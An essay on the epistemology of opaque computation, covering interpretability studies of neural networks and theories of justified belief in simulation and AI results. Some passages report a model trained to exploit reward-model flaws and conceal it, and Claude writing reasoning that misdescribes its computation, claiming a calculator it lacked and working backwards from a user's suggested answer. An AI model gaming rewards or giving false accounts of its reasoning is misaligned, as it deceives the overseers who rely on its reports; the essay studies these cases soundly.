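One of the most complete successes concerns a small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network, from examples alone, to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 "modulo 113", which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models, but it had only one layer and, judging by its dimensions, about 227,000 weights.

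The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it answered nearly all the other pairs correctly too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The team found that the network had learned to add on a circle. Imagine a clock face with 113 marks. Mark 55 is at 175.2 degrees and mark 71 at 226.2. Adding these angles gives 401.4 degrees, which is once round the clock plus 41.4 degrees, the position of mark 13. The network works with the sines and cosines of such angles and combines them by two formulas from school trigonometry:

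cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer is at an angle of zero, so it scores 1.

On this clock alone, the wrong answer 12 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13. The network avoids this problem by using five clocks, on which each number's angle is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 on the first clock, but −0.990 on the second. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and the one off by 8 gets about 1.4.

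The researchers first suspected this algorithm because patterns in the weights repeated at these five rates. To test it, they removed the five rates from the network's activity, and the network then did no better than chance. When they removed all the other rates instead, it did slightly better than before. The five cosines also accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and using them in place of those scores reduced the error on new pairs.

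The algorithm also helped to explain grokking. The circular method grew gradually while the network was still failing on new pairs, and the sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers that had interfered with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a later account of grokking as a competition between memorising and general solutions predicted new effects, and experiments confirmed them. The review also notes that researchers usually have to analyse a finished network before they know what to measure during its training.

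The network was opaque in the way that interests Creel, because nobody had designed this algorithm, and researchers removed most of that opacity. The remaining 5 per cent matters for explaining why the network scores one pair slightly higher than another, but not for explaining how it gets the right answers.

The discovery also does not automatically apply to other networks. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that transformers trained on this task use one of two algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza". *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes Pizza as unfamiliar but interpretable. As with the two versions of the staircase light, someone who sees only correct answers cannot tell which algorithm produced them.

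The task was also unusually easy to study. The researchers could try every possible input, they knew the right answer to each, and the algorithm relied on long-established mathematical concepts. DeepSeek-V3 has about three million times as many weights as the network they studied, and nobody could list all the questions that people might ask it.

### Features and graphs in a language model

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, like the units P and Q, which mixed two facts about the switches. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of the first. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model, the largest imitation had 30 million artificial units, called features. Only about a hundred features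 are active at each word or part of a word. People label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active, which may all mention Texas, for instance.

For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the next word. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important parts. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the points and still explains about 80 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph explains. People then group similar features by hand.

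Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, the team tested the two-step route in the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

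The team also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. In one case, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line ending in that word. The researchers then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. But they found signs of planning in only about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the imitation may have lacked features for the planned words.

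These interventions are stronger evidence than a graph alone, since they change what the original model does. They show that certain features matter, but not that the researchers have found everything that matters. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a judgement about prompts they chose, so it doesn't mean they understand a quarter of the model. Even for the successful prompts, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

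The gaps exist partly because the imitation does not fully match the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested an imitation of a smaller model on prompts for which that model's prediction was correct but not very confident. The imitation predicted the same next word in half the cases. Researchers add the differences between imitation and original to the graphs as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The graphs also show what information the model takes from earlier words but not why it attends to those words. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for other companies' models, accordingly says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

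In another case, the researchers knew part of the answer beforehand. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature connected with these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but for only one of the same questions when they removed the conversation format.

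One flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features connected with the flaws reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. Another flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, but the strongest influence on this behaviour came from features with no apparent connection to the flaws. The method therefore found a main cause of one behaviour and a minor cause of the other, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

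### Why written reasoning is not a record

Asking the model how it reached its answer is much easier, but its explanation may not match the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had correctly added 36 and 59, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. According to the graph, one group of features produced an estimate near 92, another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the sum ended in 5, and together they gave 95.

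The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to describe addition from people's explanations in its training texts, but to add through changes to its weights. Its description can therefore be a good account of how people add without being true of how the model did.

The same problem can affect a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it computed the root of 64, as it had written. It could not compute the cosine of 23,423 in this way, and in one answer it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no real calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

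In another case, the model had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user said he had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but it is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written reasoning changed to reach it. In the square-root problem, the model always got 8, whatever answer they suggested. These few examples show that written reasoning can misdescribe a computation, but they don't establish how often this happens.

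Yet the text also contributes to the model's computation, because the model reads what it has already written before it produces the next word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) suppressed part of a model's internal activity while it solved school mathematics problems. This hurt its performance far more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out the steps. They conclude that written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its internal activity.

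Written reasoning can thus contain relevant elements of a run, but it leaves out what happened between the words, and it may leave out more in larger models. Neel Nanda, who was first author on the modular addition study, now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, he considers written reasoning very useful for monitoring current models, because they need it for their hardest tasks. But he expects larger models to do more reasoning between one word and the next, where it leaves no text to read.

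### The network as the knowing agent

Humphreys' definition doesn't restrict the agent X to people, so one can ask whether a network is opaque to itself. Carrying out every step isn't enough for knowing the steps, since a falling stone follows the law of gravity without knowing it. A better test is whether the network can report its internal states and use them for new tasks.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for such states mainly in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer and each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the layer's activity would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts and could then use the averages to turn any pattern of activity into a ranked list of words that the model was disposed to say. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term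 for a table of such effects. The J-space, their name for the part of the activity that the lens picks out, never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activity.

In one experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity and asked what it detected. When they added the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it named lightning at the right point in its answer. It named the implanted concept in most trials. But in an earlier test, the researchers implanted nothing and began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had also found in its activity. So the reports matched something inside the model, but they do not show that it could distinguish an implanted thought from one of its own.

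The researchers also split the activity for a concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger remainder, then swapped one part or the other for the corresponding part of a different concept. For example, if the model chose soccer when asked to think of a sport, they might replace soccer with rugby. The table shows how often the new concept took effect. The first row counts cases where it became one of the model's five most likely answers, and the second counts cases where the most likely answer changed to fit it.

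| Task | J-space part exchanged | Remainder exchanged | Remainder exchanged, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item it has chosen from a category | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a question that requires an unstated intermediate step | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The first row is not very surprising, because the researchers had defined the J-space by its effect on words. The second row is better evidence that the model uses the same states to reason without writing anything down. For instance, when the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

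However, the network also uses information that it cannot report in this way. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed length, it started new lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked the length. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and the line breaks did not change when the researchers replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties. When they instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered 46. The same replacement then changed its answer to 65.

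This suggests that a network is at least partly opaque to itself, because it cannot always report the information it uses. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache point out that people have a similar limitation, since they can introspect mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often invent explanations for the rest. They think the false account of addition may be a similar case, but caution that researchers have not yet documented this well enough.

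Nanda's team repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from another developer, and got similar results. Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but he is less sure about the finer claims. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping an intermediate concept such as "France" took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer "Paris", which suggests two separate steps. In some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two swaps worked about equally well. That result would also fit a model that merely combined a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital, although Nanda thinks that explanation unlikely.

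He also stresses that the lens finds the quantities a model stores, not how it computes them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, which reveals the order of the steps but not how the model doubled 21. The lens also produces only a list of single words, some of which make no sense to the researchers.

### Another AI system as interpreter

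Labelling 30 million features at one a minute, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would take a person about 284 years. Researchers can instead have another AI system write the labels. Some systems describe a whole pattern of activity in sentences. One design turns the activity into text and then tries to reconstruct the activity from the text, so that training favours descriptions that preserve information. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods may still describe things that are not in the activity.

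If X is the labelling system, the network might become less opaque to X without becoming less opaque to people. A person who only reads a label relies on the system that wrote it, just as the student who uses a checking program relies on its report. But she can also test the label herself. If a feature is labelled "Texas", activating a California feature in its place should change the network's answer about Dallas. If it does, she has evidence of her own and needs to rely less on the system.

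She cannot do this for all 30 million labels, and a random sample would probably miss a rare mistake, as it would in the long pendulum run. The mistake might be in the label of a feature that makes the model behave dangerously in unusual circumstances.

Even correct labels simplify what features respond to. One of the features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" responds to the state's law and government, which were hardly relevant to the question about Dallas. A person who knew every label would also be like Beisbart's Susan, who has checked every calculation but may not see how the calculations are connected. That person would need a summary, and if an AI system wrote it, the system would decide what to leave out. People can therefore know a network through another system's explanation only as far as they can follow and test that explanation.

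### Contingent or essential

The results so far don't show whether the opacity of networks is contingent or essential. Researchers have removed some of it, but the definition requires knowledge of all the relevant elements, and finding some of them doesn't show that people could find the rest. The explanations are also partial and simplified, but this doesn't show that the opacity is essential, because attribution graphs date from 2025 and people may still be able to find what such a new method has missed.

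The small network's opacity was contingent if the purpose is to know how it adds. This conclusion covers only that process and that purpose. The Dallas experiment is weaker evidence that a network's opacity can be contingent, because the researchers established one route to the answer but also saw a shortcut and left some of the activity unexplained.

A large model may have learned too many things for any method to make them all known to one person. A complete account of what it has learned would have to include a vast number of names, facts and turns of phrase. If nobody could learn them all in a lifetime, the model is essentially opaque in this respect. An encyclopedia is opaque to its readers in the same way, but they don't mind as long as they can look up the entry they need. Interpretability research could be very useful if it provided something like an index to what the model has learned.

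An element that people could not understand at all would be more serious. The lists of words that make no sense may be a sign of one. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these lists come from flaws in the method, from concepts without a single-word name or from real content that people fail to recognise. Even in the last case, someone might develop the missing concept, just as researchers described the Pizza algorithm, which had been unfamiliar until then.

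The best evidence that networks are essentially opaque is how quickly explanations of them grow. If a tenth of the nodes in an attribution graph account for 80 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains, the last 20 per cent takes the other nine tenths. An accurate explanation might therefore be too long for a person to follow. However, the length also depends on which features the researchers use. Listing the adding network's answers takes a table of 12,769 entries, but a few formulas with sines and cosines, plus five numbers, are nearly enough to describe them.

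To make a stronger case for contingent opacity, researchers would need to explain some broad ability of a large model, such as answering multi-step questions, in a form that a person could go through in full. The explanation would have to predict the effects of interventions on randomly chosen prompts with little residual error, and other teams would have to confirm it. Success on prompts that the researchers selected because their method worked on them would not be enough.

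To show that the opacity is essential, someone would have to prove that every sufficiently accurate explanation of a particular network is too long for a human to follow or contains something no human could understand. Repeated failures to find a short explanation would make this more likely but would not prove it. The results of Adolfi and colleagues do not prove it either, because they concern the hardest cases and not a given network. The claim of essential opacity is currently well supported for the arithmetic of large networks, but for the rules they have learned it is a prediction about future research.

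## Justified belief in the results of an opaque process

Scientists and officials use forecasts and classifications every day without waiting for anyone to make the underlying calculations transparent. Durán and Formanek ask whether they are justified in believing such results. They start from a sceptical argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is justified in believing a result only if she can survey the process that produced it.
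2. Nobody can survey an essentially opaque process.
3. Therefore, nobody is justified in believing the result of an essentially opaque process.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep believing the results of climate simulations has to reject one of the premises. Newman rejects the second premise for well-designed software, and Teller would have rejected it for the four-colour theorem, since he counted the computer's check as a survey. But if people have to check the steps themselves, nobody can survey a large simulation or a language model, however well designed it is. The other replies mostly concern the first premise.

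The argument applies only to beliefs that depend on the simulation run, so it does not affect someone who knows the pendulum's future position from the exact solution. For most simulations, however, no exact solution is available.

The first premise is also less plausible than it looks, because people make mistakes when they survey a process. Suppose a student averages one slip per thousand steps. Her chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a slip is about one in 22,000, so a well-tested computer deserves more trust than her survey. If surveying a long calculation doesn't justify belief in its result, that belief needs another justification.

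### Reliability in place of inspection

Durán and Formanek's answer, computational reliabilism, is a version of a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Durán and Formanek's version, the process is a reliable computer simulation and the belief is about its results, for example that the Arctic will warm by a certain amount. They reject the first premise because, on their view, the simulation has to be reliable but nobody has to survey it.

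They borrow an example from Goldman to explain what reliability adds to a single success. An unreliable espresso machine can make a good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes one, the next will probably be good too. A customer can benefit from this without knowing how the machine works. A reliable machine can still make an occasional bad cup, so a simulation does not have to be right every time to be reliable.

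Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this for belief in the simulation's result, but they think a scientist who calls a testing procedure reliable should be able to give reasons. Otherwise the theory could not explain why scientists put so much effort into testing. The reasons also matter because a simulation may depend on other processes. For instance, if Schelling's model of segregation is supposed to start from a random arrangement of squares, a faulty random number generator can spoil the result. Justified belief in the result therefore requires a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

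This admission doesn't put them in a worse position than the sceptic. A person who checks a calculation by hand relies on her memory and arithmetic, and she cannot justify those without relying on them again. But their second requirement brings back a weaker form of the first premise. Scientists must examine the evidence that the run is reliable, though they need not survey the run itself. This is reasonable, because a report on a few hundred tests is short enough to read.

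A more practical difficulty is that a process can be reliable for some cases and unreliable for others. For example, the pendulum formula for small swings works for a release at 5 degrees but not for one at 60, so whether it is reliable depends on which swings one has in mind. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. Anyone who claims that a simulation is reliable should therefore specify for which cases.

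### Four sources of reliability in a simulation

Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Scientists can gather all four without following every step of a run. Their main example is a study by Ajelli and colleagues (2010), who compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy.

The first source is verification and validation. Programmers verify an epidemic simulation by testing whether its numerical methods give correct solutions and whether it runs properly on a particular computer with particular software. They also look for errors in the input data, the approximations and how people read the output. To validate it, scientists compare its results with measurements, such as the recorded cases of a past epidemic. They then estimate how accurate it will be under the conditions they want to use it in and decide whether that is enough. Durán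 and Formanek consider this a strong source because it rests on mathematics and observation. However, the estimate for new conditions is an extrapolation, and it is the part that matters most when a new disease appears.

The second source is robustness analysis, in which scientists look for a result that several different models share. If the models differ enough, the shared result is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of any one of them. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, whose account they follow, requires changes to the structure of the models, so running one model with different numbers isn't enough. One of the Italian simulations represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the population into a grid and treated the people within each area as more or less alike. The two gave nearly the same time for the epidemic's peak, but the second predicted an epidemic 5 to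 10 per cent larger because it left out the detailed structure of people's contacts.

Durán and Formanek conclude that the core of both simulations corresponds very well to the actual timing of the epidemic. That is too strong, because the agreement they report is between two simulations, not between a simulation and a real epidemic. Ajelli and colleagues had also given both simulations the same starting conditions. Simulations that share a mistaken assumption about how the disease spreads could agree on the wrong timing. The agreement is good evidence only that the predicted timing does not depend on the features in which the two simulations differ.

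The third source is a history of successes and failures. Scientists can draw on a technique's past record when they use it again to build a simulation. For example, the Italian simulation of individuals used a gravity model, a method from transport research, to estimate how people commute between towns. The method's record in transport research is a reason to trust it for commuting in an epidemic simulation. But Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good record in one field may fail in another, and people may commute quite differently once they are afraid of infection.

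The fourth source is expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions behind a simulation and judge whether its results fall within the expected range. Ajelli and colleagues, for instance, had expected the difference of 5 to 10 per cent. Durán and Formanek consider expertise weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Expertise has a larger role in climate science, where validation data are scarce. But an expert who rejects every result outside the expected range will also reject true results that nobody expected.

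These four sources are not independent. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that experts decide both which models are different enough to compare and which past successes are relevant. They offer no way to measure how much each source contributes. Scientists can learn from their account what kinds of evidence to look for, but not how much is enough.

### The same sources for a neural network

The four sources are harder to apply to a neural network, as a medical case discussed in Sullivan's *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022) shows. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and let the others recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate of the models they tried.

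Verification gives less reason to trust a neural network's results than a simulation's. Programmers can test whether the training program adjusts the weights correctly, but they have no equation for the risk of death to compare the trained network against. Justification therefore depends mostly on validation, which for a network usually means testing it on cases that were not used in training.

In the pneumonia case, a test of this kind would have missed the most important error. A simpler model with readable rules, trained on the same data, showed that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers concluded that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and they did not put the network into use. In a test on other hospital patients, the pattern would have counted as correct, because those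 with asthma had also received intensive care. The pattern would have become dangerous only when a doctor relied on the prediction to send a patient with asthma home.

The other sources, except expert knowledge, would not have helped much either. The network and the simpler model probably agreed about asthma, but only because they had learned from the same records, so their agreement was not evidence of robustness. A long history of correct predictions in hospitals would have been equally misleading. Only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see what was wrong, although Durán and Formanek consider this kind of source weak on its own.

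A track record can also fail when nobody intervenes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports a study by Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022), who used 2,000 simulated universes with about a million galaxies. Their machine-learning model could use the properties of a single galaxy to estimate, to within 10 per cent, how much matter its universe contained. But a model trained on one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. The real universe may differ from both, so a model's good score on either family is little reason to trust its estimate from a real galaxy.

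Random testing has the same limit. As with the steps of the pendulum run, a large sample without mistakes shows that frequent mistakes are unlikely, but only if new cases come from the same source as the sample. It also does not cover cases that someone has chosen to deceive the network. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* gives the example of images with a few altered pixels, which a person may not notice but which can make a network fail.

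Simulations also fail in unfamiliar conditions, but scientists often have a theory that suggests where. For example, anyone who knows the assumption behind the small-swing formula can predict that it will fail for large swings. According to Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024), there is no widely accepted mathematical theory of when and why deep networks succeed on new cases. Users of a network therefore depend more on its past performance than users of a simulation do, and they know less about which new cases that performance is a guide to.

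A commercial language model's track record may come from a different system than the one people are now using. In a comment on Schliesser's post, a reader who works in operations research pointed out that companies can change the training or the surrounding software without warning their users.

### Durán's case against transparency

In *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Durán argues that looking inside a neural network would not justify belief in its results. His later work extends reliabilism from simulations to algorithms in general, including AI systems. He finds support in Humphreys, who wrote in his 2004 book that people have to "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" because they cannot do without the computer's speed.

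His first argument is that transparency leads to a regress. Suppose a bank uses a second program to explain why its network refused a loan. To believe the explanation, one has to know that the second program works. If that program is opaque too, one needs a third program to explain it, and so on. Defenders of transparency can stop the regress with a program that people understand directly, such as a short list of rules, or they can replace the network with such a program.

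Durán's second argument is that justifying an algorithm's output with evidence from the algorithm itself is circular. He uses an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), in which a network classifies a photograph of a husky. A saliency map highlights the parts of the photograph that mattered for this classification. One can also make such a map for the answer "transverse flute", and it supports that answer just as well, so the maps give no reason to prefer either answer.

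Some writers want to add information about a system's surroundings, such as the people it affects or the patterns it responds to. Durán replies that this outside information would then be what justifies belief in the results, as reliabilists already hold.

The regress is not a good reason to prefer reliabilism, since Durán and Formanek's chain of reliable processes has no known end either. The husky example shows that saliency maps can be poor evidence, but other evidence from inside a system is much better. For example, a programmer who finds a plus sign where there should be a minus sign has an excellent reason to disbelieve the output. Lindsey and colleagues also tested a prediction that could have failed when they replaced the Texas features with California features.

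Durán is right that knowing how a system works cannot by itself show that its results are true. Although the rule about asthma was readable, using it to guide treatment would have been dangerous. But people discovered the problem because they could read the rule. Evidence about how a system works is therefore best treated as a fifth source of reliability, which scientists can combine with the other four.

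### Trust without evidence of reliability

The philosopher Tyler Burge has a different reason for rejecting the first premise. He distinguishes justification, which requires reasons the person can give, from entitlement, a right to believe something without such reasons. In 1993 he argued that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. For example, a visitor who asks a stranger the way to the station may believe the answer without first investigating whether the stranger is honest. Burge applied this idea to computer proofs in 1998, and Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended it to simulations in 2014.

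On this view, a scientist with good grounds for her model and her data may accept what the computer derives from them, as long as nothing suggests that it has gone wrong. Durán and Formanek's reliabilism requires scientists to have reasons for calling their tests reliable, whereas on the entitlement view the doubter needs a reason. The entitlement view fits everyday life well, since hardly anyone tests a pocket calculator before using it.

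Symons and Alvarado objected in a 2019 paper that science has stricter norms than everyday conversation. In their view, trust in a simulation has to be based on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. They had already argued in 2016 that people need a clear idea of the errors in a computational method before they can decide how much to trust it.

The example of the calculator supports their objection more than Burge's view. People trust a calculator without testing it because calculators have worked well for decades, but they would hesitate to trust an unknown program written the day before. Users who seem entitled to believe a calculator without evidence may therefore be relying on evidence they no longer think about.

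Burge's principle may also justify less than it seems to, because reasons for doubt can override it. Scientists have reasons to doubt large programs in general, such as the poor accuracy Hatton found, and researchers have documented many ways neural networks fail. Anyone who knows this needs evidence that her own program is better, even if Burge is right about testimony. Entitlement is more plausible for people without access to such evidence, such as a commuter checking the weather forecast.

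### Understanding and the link to the world

A person can be justified in believing a prediction without understanding why it is true. A doctor might know from long experience that a network estimates the risk to pneumonia patients accurately and still learn nothing about what makes pneumonia dangerous. Sullivan is mainly interested in this kind of understanding. She argues that the real obstacle to it is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and that opacity as such does not prevent it.

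According to Sullivan, researchers can use a network to understand a disease without following its calculations. They need to know roughly which features the network relies on and have outside evidence that these features matter in the disease itself. In the pneumonia case, the link between the features and the disease was weak. Asthma predicted survival in the data only because of the treatment that patients with asthma received, so the pattern gave no insight into who could safely stay at home.

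Sullivan is right that knowing more about the network's arithmetic would not have supplied this link. But her example also shows that one often has to remove some opacity to discover that a link is missing. The researchers could ask whether asthma really protects patients only once they suspected that the network treated it that way, and they learned this from the simpler model. Sullivan allows for this by assuming that existing techniques can reveal the main features a network uses. Her claim that opacity does little harm to understanding therefore applies to the network's calculations, but ignorance of what the network has learned to respond to can do a great deal of harm.

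The main point of her chapter is that how strong the link has to be depends partly on what is at stake. Researchers always risk accepting a wrong model, and they have to decide how much risk to take. Sending a patient with asthma home could kill her, so the researchers had good reason to demand strong evidence. A wrong estimate of the matter in the universe is unlikely to hurt anyone. The same network, with the same evidence for it, could therefore be acceptable for one purpose but not for another.

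### Hypotheses that scientists test in other ways

Scientists can sometimes use a neural network's output without having to believe it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses the old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. He argues that opacity is harmless in the context of discovery. It doesn't matter whether a chemist got an idea from a dream or from a neural network, as long as the experiments that confirm it are sound.

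One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent. Some are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, and others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but did not know how.

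Davies and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, while guessing would have given about 25 per cent, so there was probably a connection to be found. The team then measured which inputs influenced the predictions most and found that three of them stood out. From these the mathematicians constructed a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that violated their first guess, refined it and proved the following theorem for every knot K of a large class, the hyperbolic knots:

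|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot becomes, and c is the same constant for all these knots. The theorem implies that twice the signature is close to the slope unless the volume is large or the space is very narrow somewhere.

The network does not appear in the proof, so the theorem would be just as certain if the network turned out to be full of errors. One could object that the mathematicians had to interpret the network to find the three important inputs. Duede answers that they could also have found them by training networks on different combinations of inputs, and that the proof does not depend on how they found them.

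Duede does not reject the sceptical argument's first premise when scientists treat the results as findings. He thinks that success on test data usually falls short of the justification a discipline demands, and that nobody has yet established another account of why such results are reliable. Durán and Formanek would disagree, since they had proposed computational reliabilism four years earlier. Duede avoids the sceptical conclusion only because the mathematicians never had to rely on the network's output as their grounds for believing the theorem.

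His argument is convincing for knots, but it covers only some uses of networks. A proof can settle a claim about knots, but nobody can prove a flood forecast before the flood. Opacity may also do some harm in discovery itself. If a network fails to detect a promising connection, scientists may never consider it, and no later test will reveal the omission.

### Faster methods for black hole images

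The Event Horizon Telescope produces more data than its astronomers can analyse with their current methods. The first image of the black hole M87* appeared in 2019, from observations made in 2017. An image from the 2018 data appeared in 2024, and one from the 2021 data in 2025. So far the telescope has observed for about a week a year, but a planned extension would observe for about three months. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* considers when astronomers could rely on it.

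People can justify believing an opaque process's results by checking them, as astronomers did in a search for asteroids in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers had found 1,488 asteroid trails, and a neural network trained on their work then proposed 2,487 new ones. Astronomers checked these and confirmed 1,701, or about 68 per cent. They did not need to know how the network worked, because people can recognise an asteroid trail by sight. However, checking the proposals can't show how many trails the network missed. To estimate that number, someone would have to search a sample of the pictures in which the network proposed no trails.

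No one can check a black hole image by looking at the black hole. The telescope's data are also so sparse that many different images would fit them, so every imaging method has to make assumptions to fill the gaps. The astronomers therefore used several methods and compared the results. They accepted the ring because it appeared across methods, but did not trust the positions of bright spots on it, which varied from method to method.

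*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* proposes treating opaque networks similarly. The training data should include a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and astronomers should keep track of any bias their choices introduce. They should first test a network on objects and at resolutions they have already studied by other means. If it does well, they may use it to monitor the same black holes over the years and check any surprising results against an older method. Outside these familiar cases, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

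The PRIMO method, which produced the sharper image of M87*, fails this last test. Astronomers trained it on 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, whose mass they had set partly on the basis of the first image. They then applied it to the same 2017 data that had produced that image. If the two images agree, this is partly because the simulations already relied on some of the earlier results. The extra detail in the sharper image is even less trustworthy, because it comes from the simulations and no independent method can confirm it yet.

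According to the paper, astronomers have little need to be able to explain a network that meets these conditions. This is persuasive for routine monitoring, where they can fall back on slower methods that work, but it is of little use in fields without such methods. The pneumonia network might also have met the first three conditions, unless someone had realised that patients at home differed from those in its training data.

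### Reliance on experts and organisations

Long before they had computers, scientists depended on results they could not check. A physicist in a large collaboration relies on colleagues whose methods she does not understand. Many philosophers think she has to trust them, which involves more than treating them as reliable. One can trust only someone who can be held responsible for her actions, so it makes sense to feel betrayed by a careless colleague but not by a broken thermometer.

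Inkeri Koskinen argues in a 2024 paper that AI does not fit this picture. She holds that a neural network cannot be an object of trust, because it cannot be accountable for its results. It also differs from an ordinary instrument, because its opacity is essential and no accountable colleague understands it fully. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how scientists can depend on AI. Peters (2024) replied that scientists do not need full transparency to trust AI-based science, and Ortmann (2025) argued that their dependence on AI poses no new problem.

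The critics have a point, because the people who build and test a network are accountable for what they say about it. If a team reports that its network made no mistakes on 3,000 test cases, other scientists can trust the team in the ordinary way and merely rely on the network. But the difference Koskinen noticed is real, because a colleague can explain how she reached a result, admit that she is unsure of part of it and withdraw it when she finds a mistake. The team can do this for its tests, but not for a particular answer the network gave.

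Duede reached a related conclusion in a second 2022 paper, *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*. He thinks that deep learning resembles both instruments and experts, but that the justifications for believing instruments or experts do not apply to deep learning.

Schliesser is more inclined to see continuity. When a reader suggested that relying on a language model is much like relying on human experts, he agreed that the opacity is of the same character. He compares it with the opacity of bureaucracies. Following Rousseau, he notes that rulers need officials because they can't be everywhere at once, but they can't follow everything the officials do. So governments appoint auditors and inspectors, who create further processes that nobody at the top can follow. Schliesser thinks managing such ignorance has been central to the art of government since the eighteenth century.

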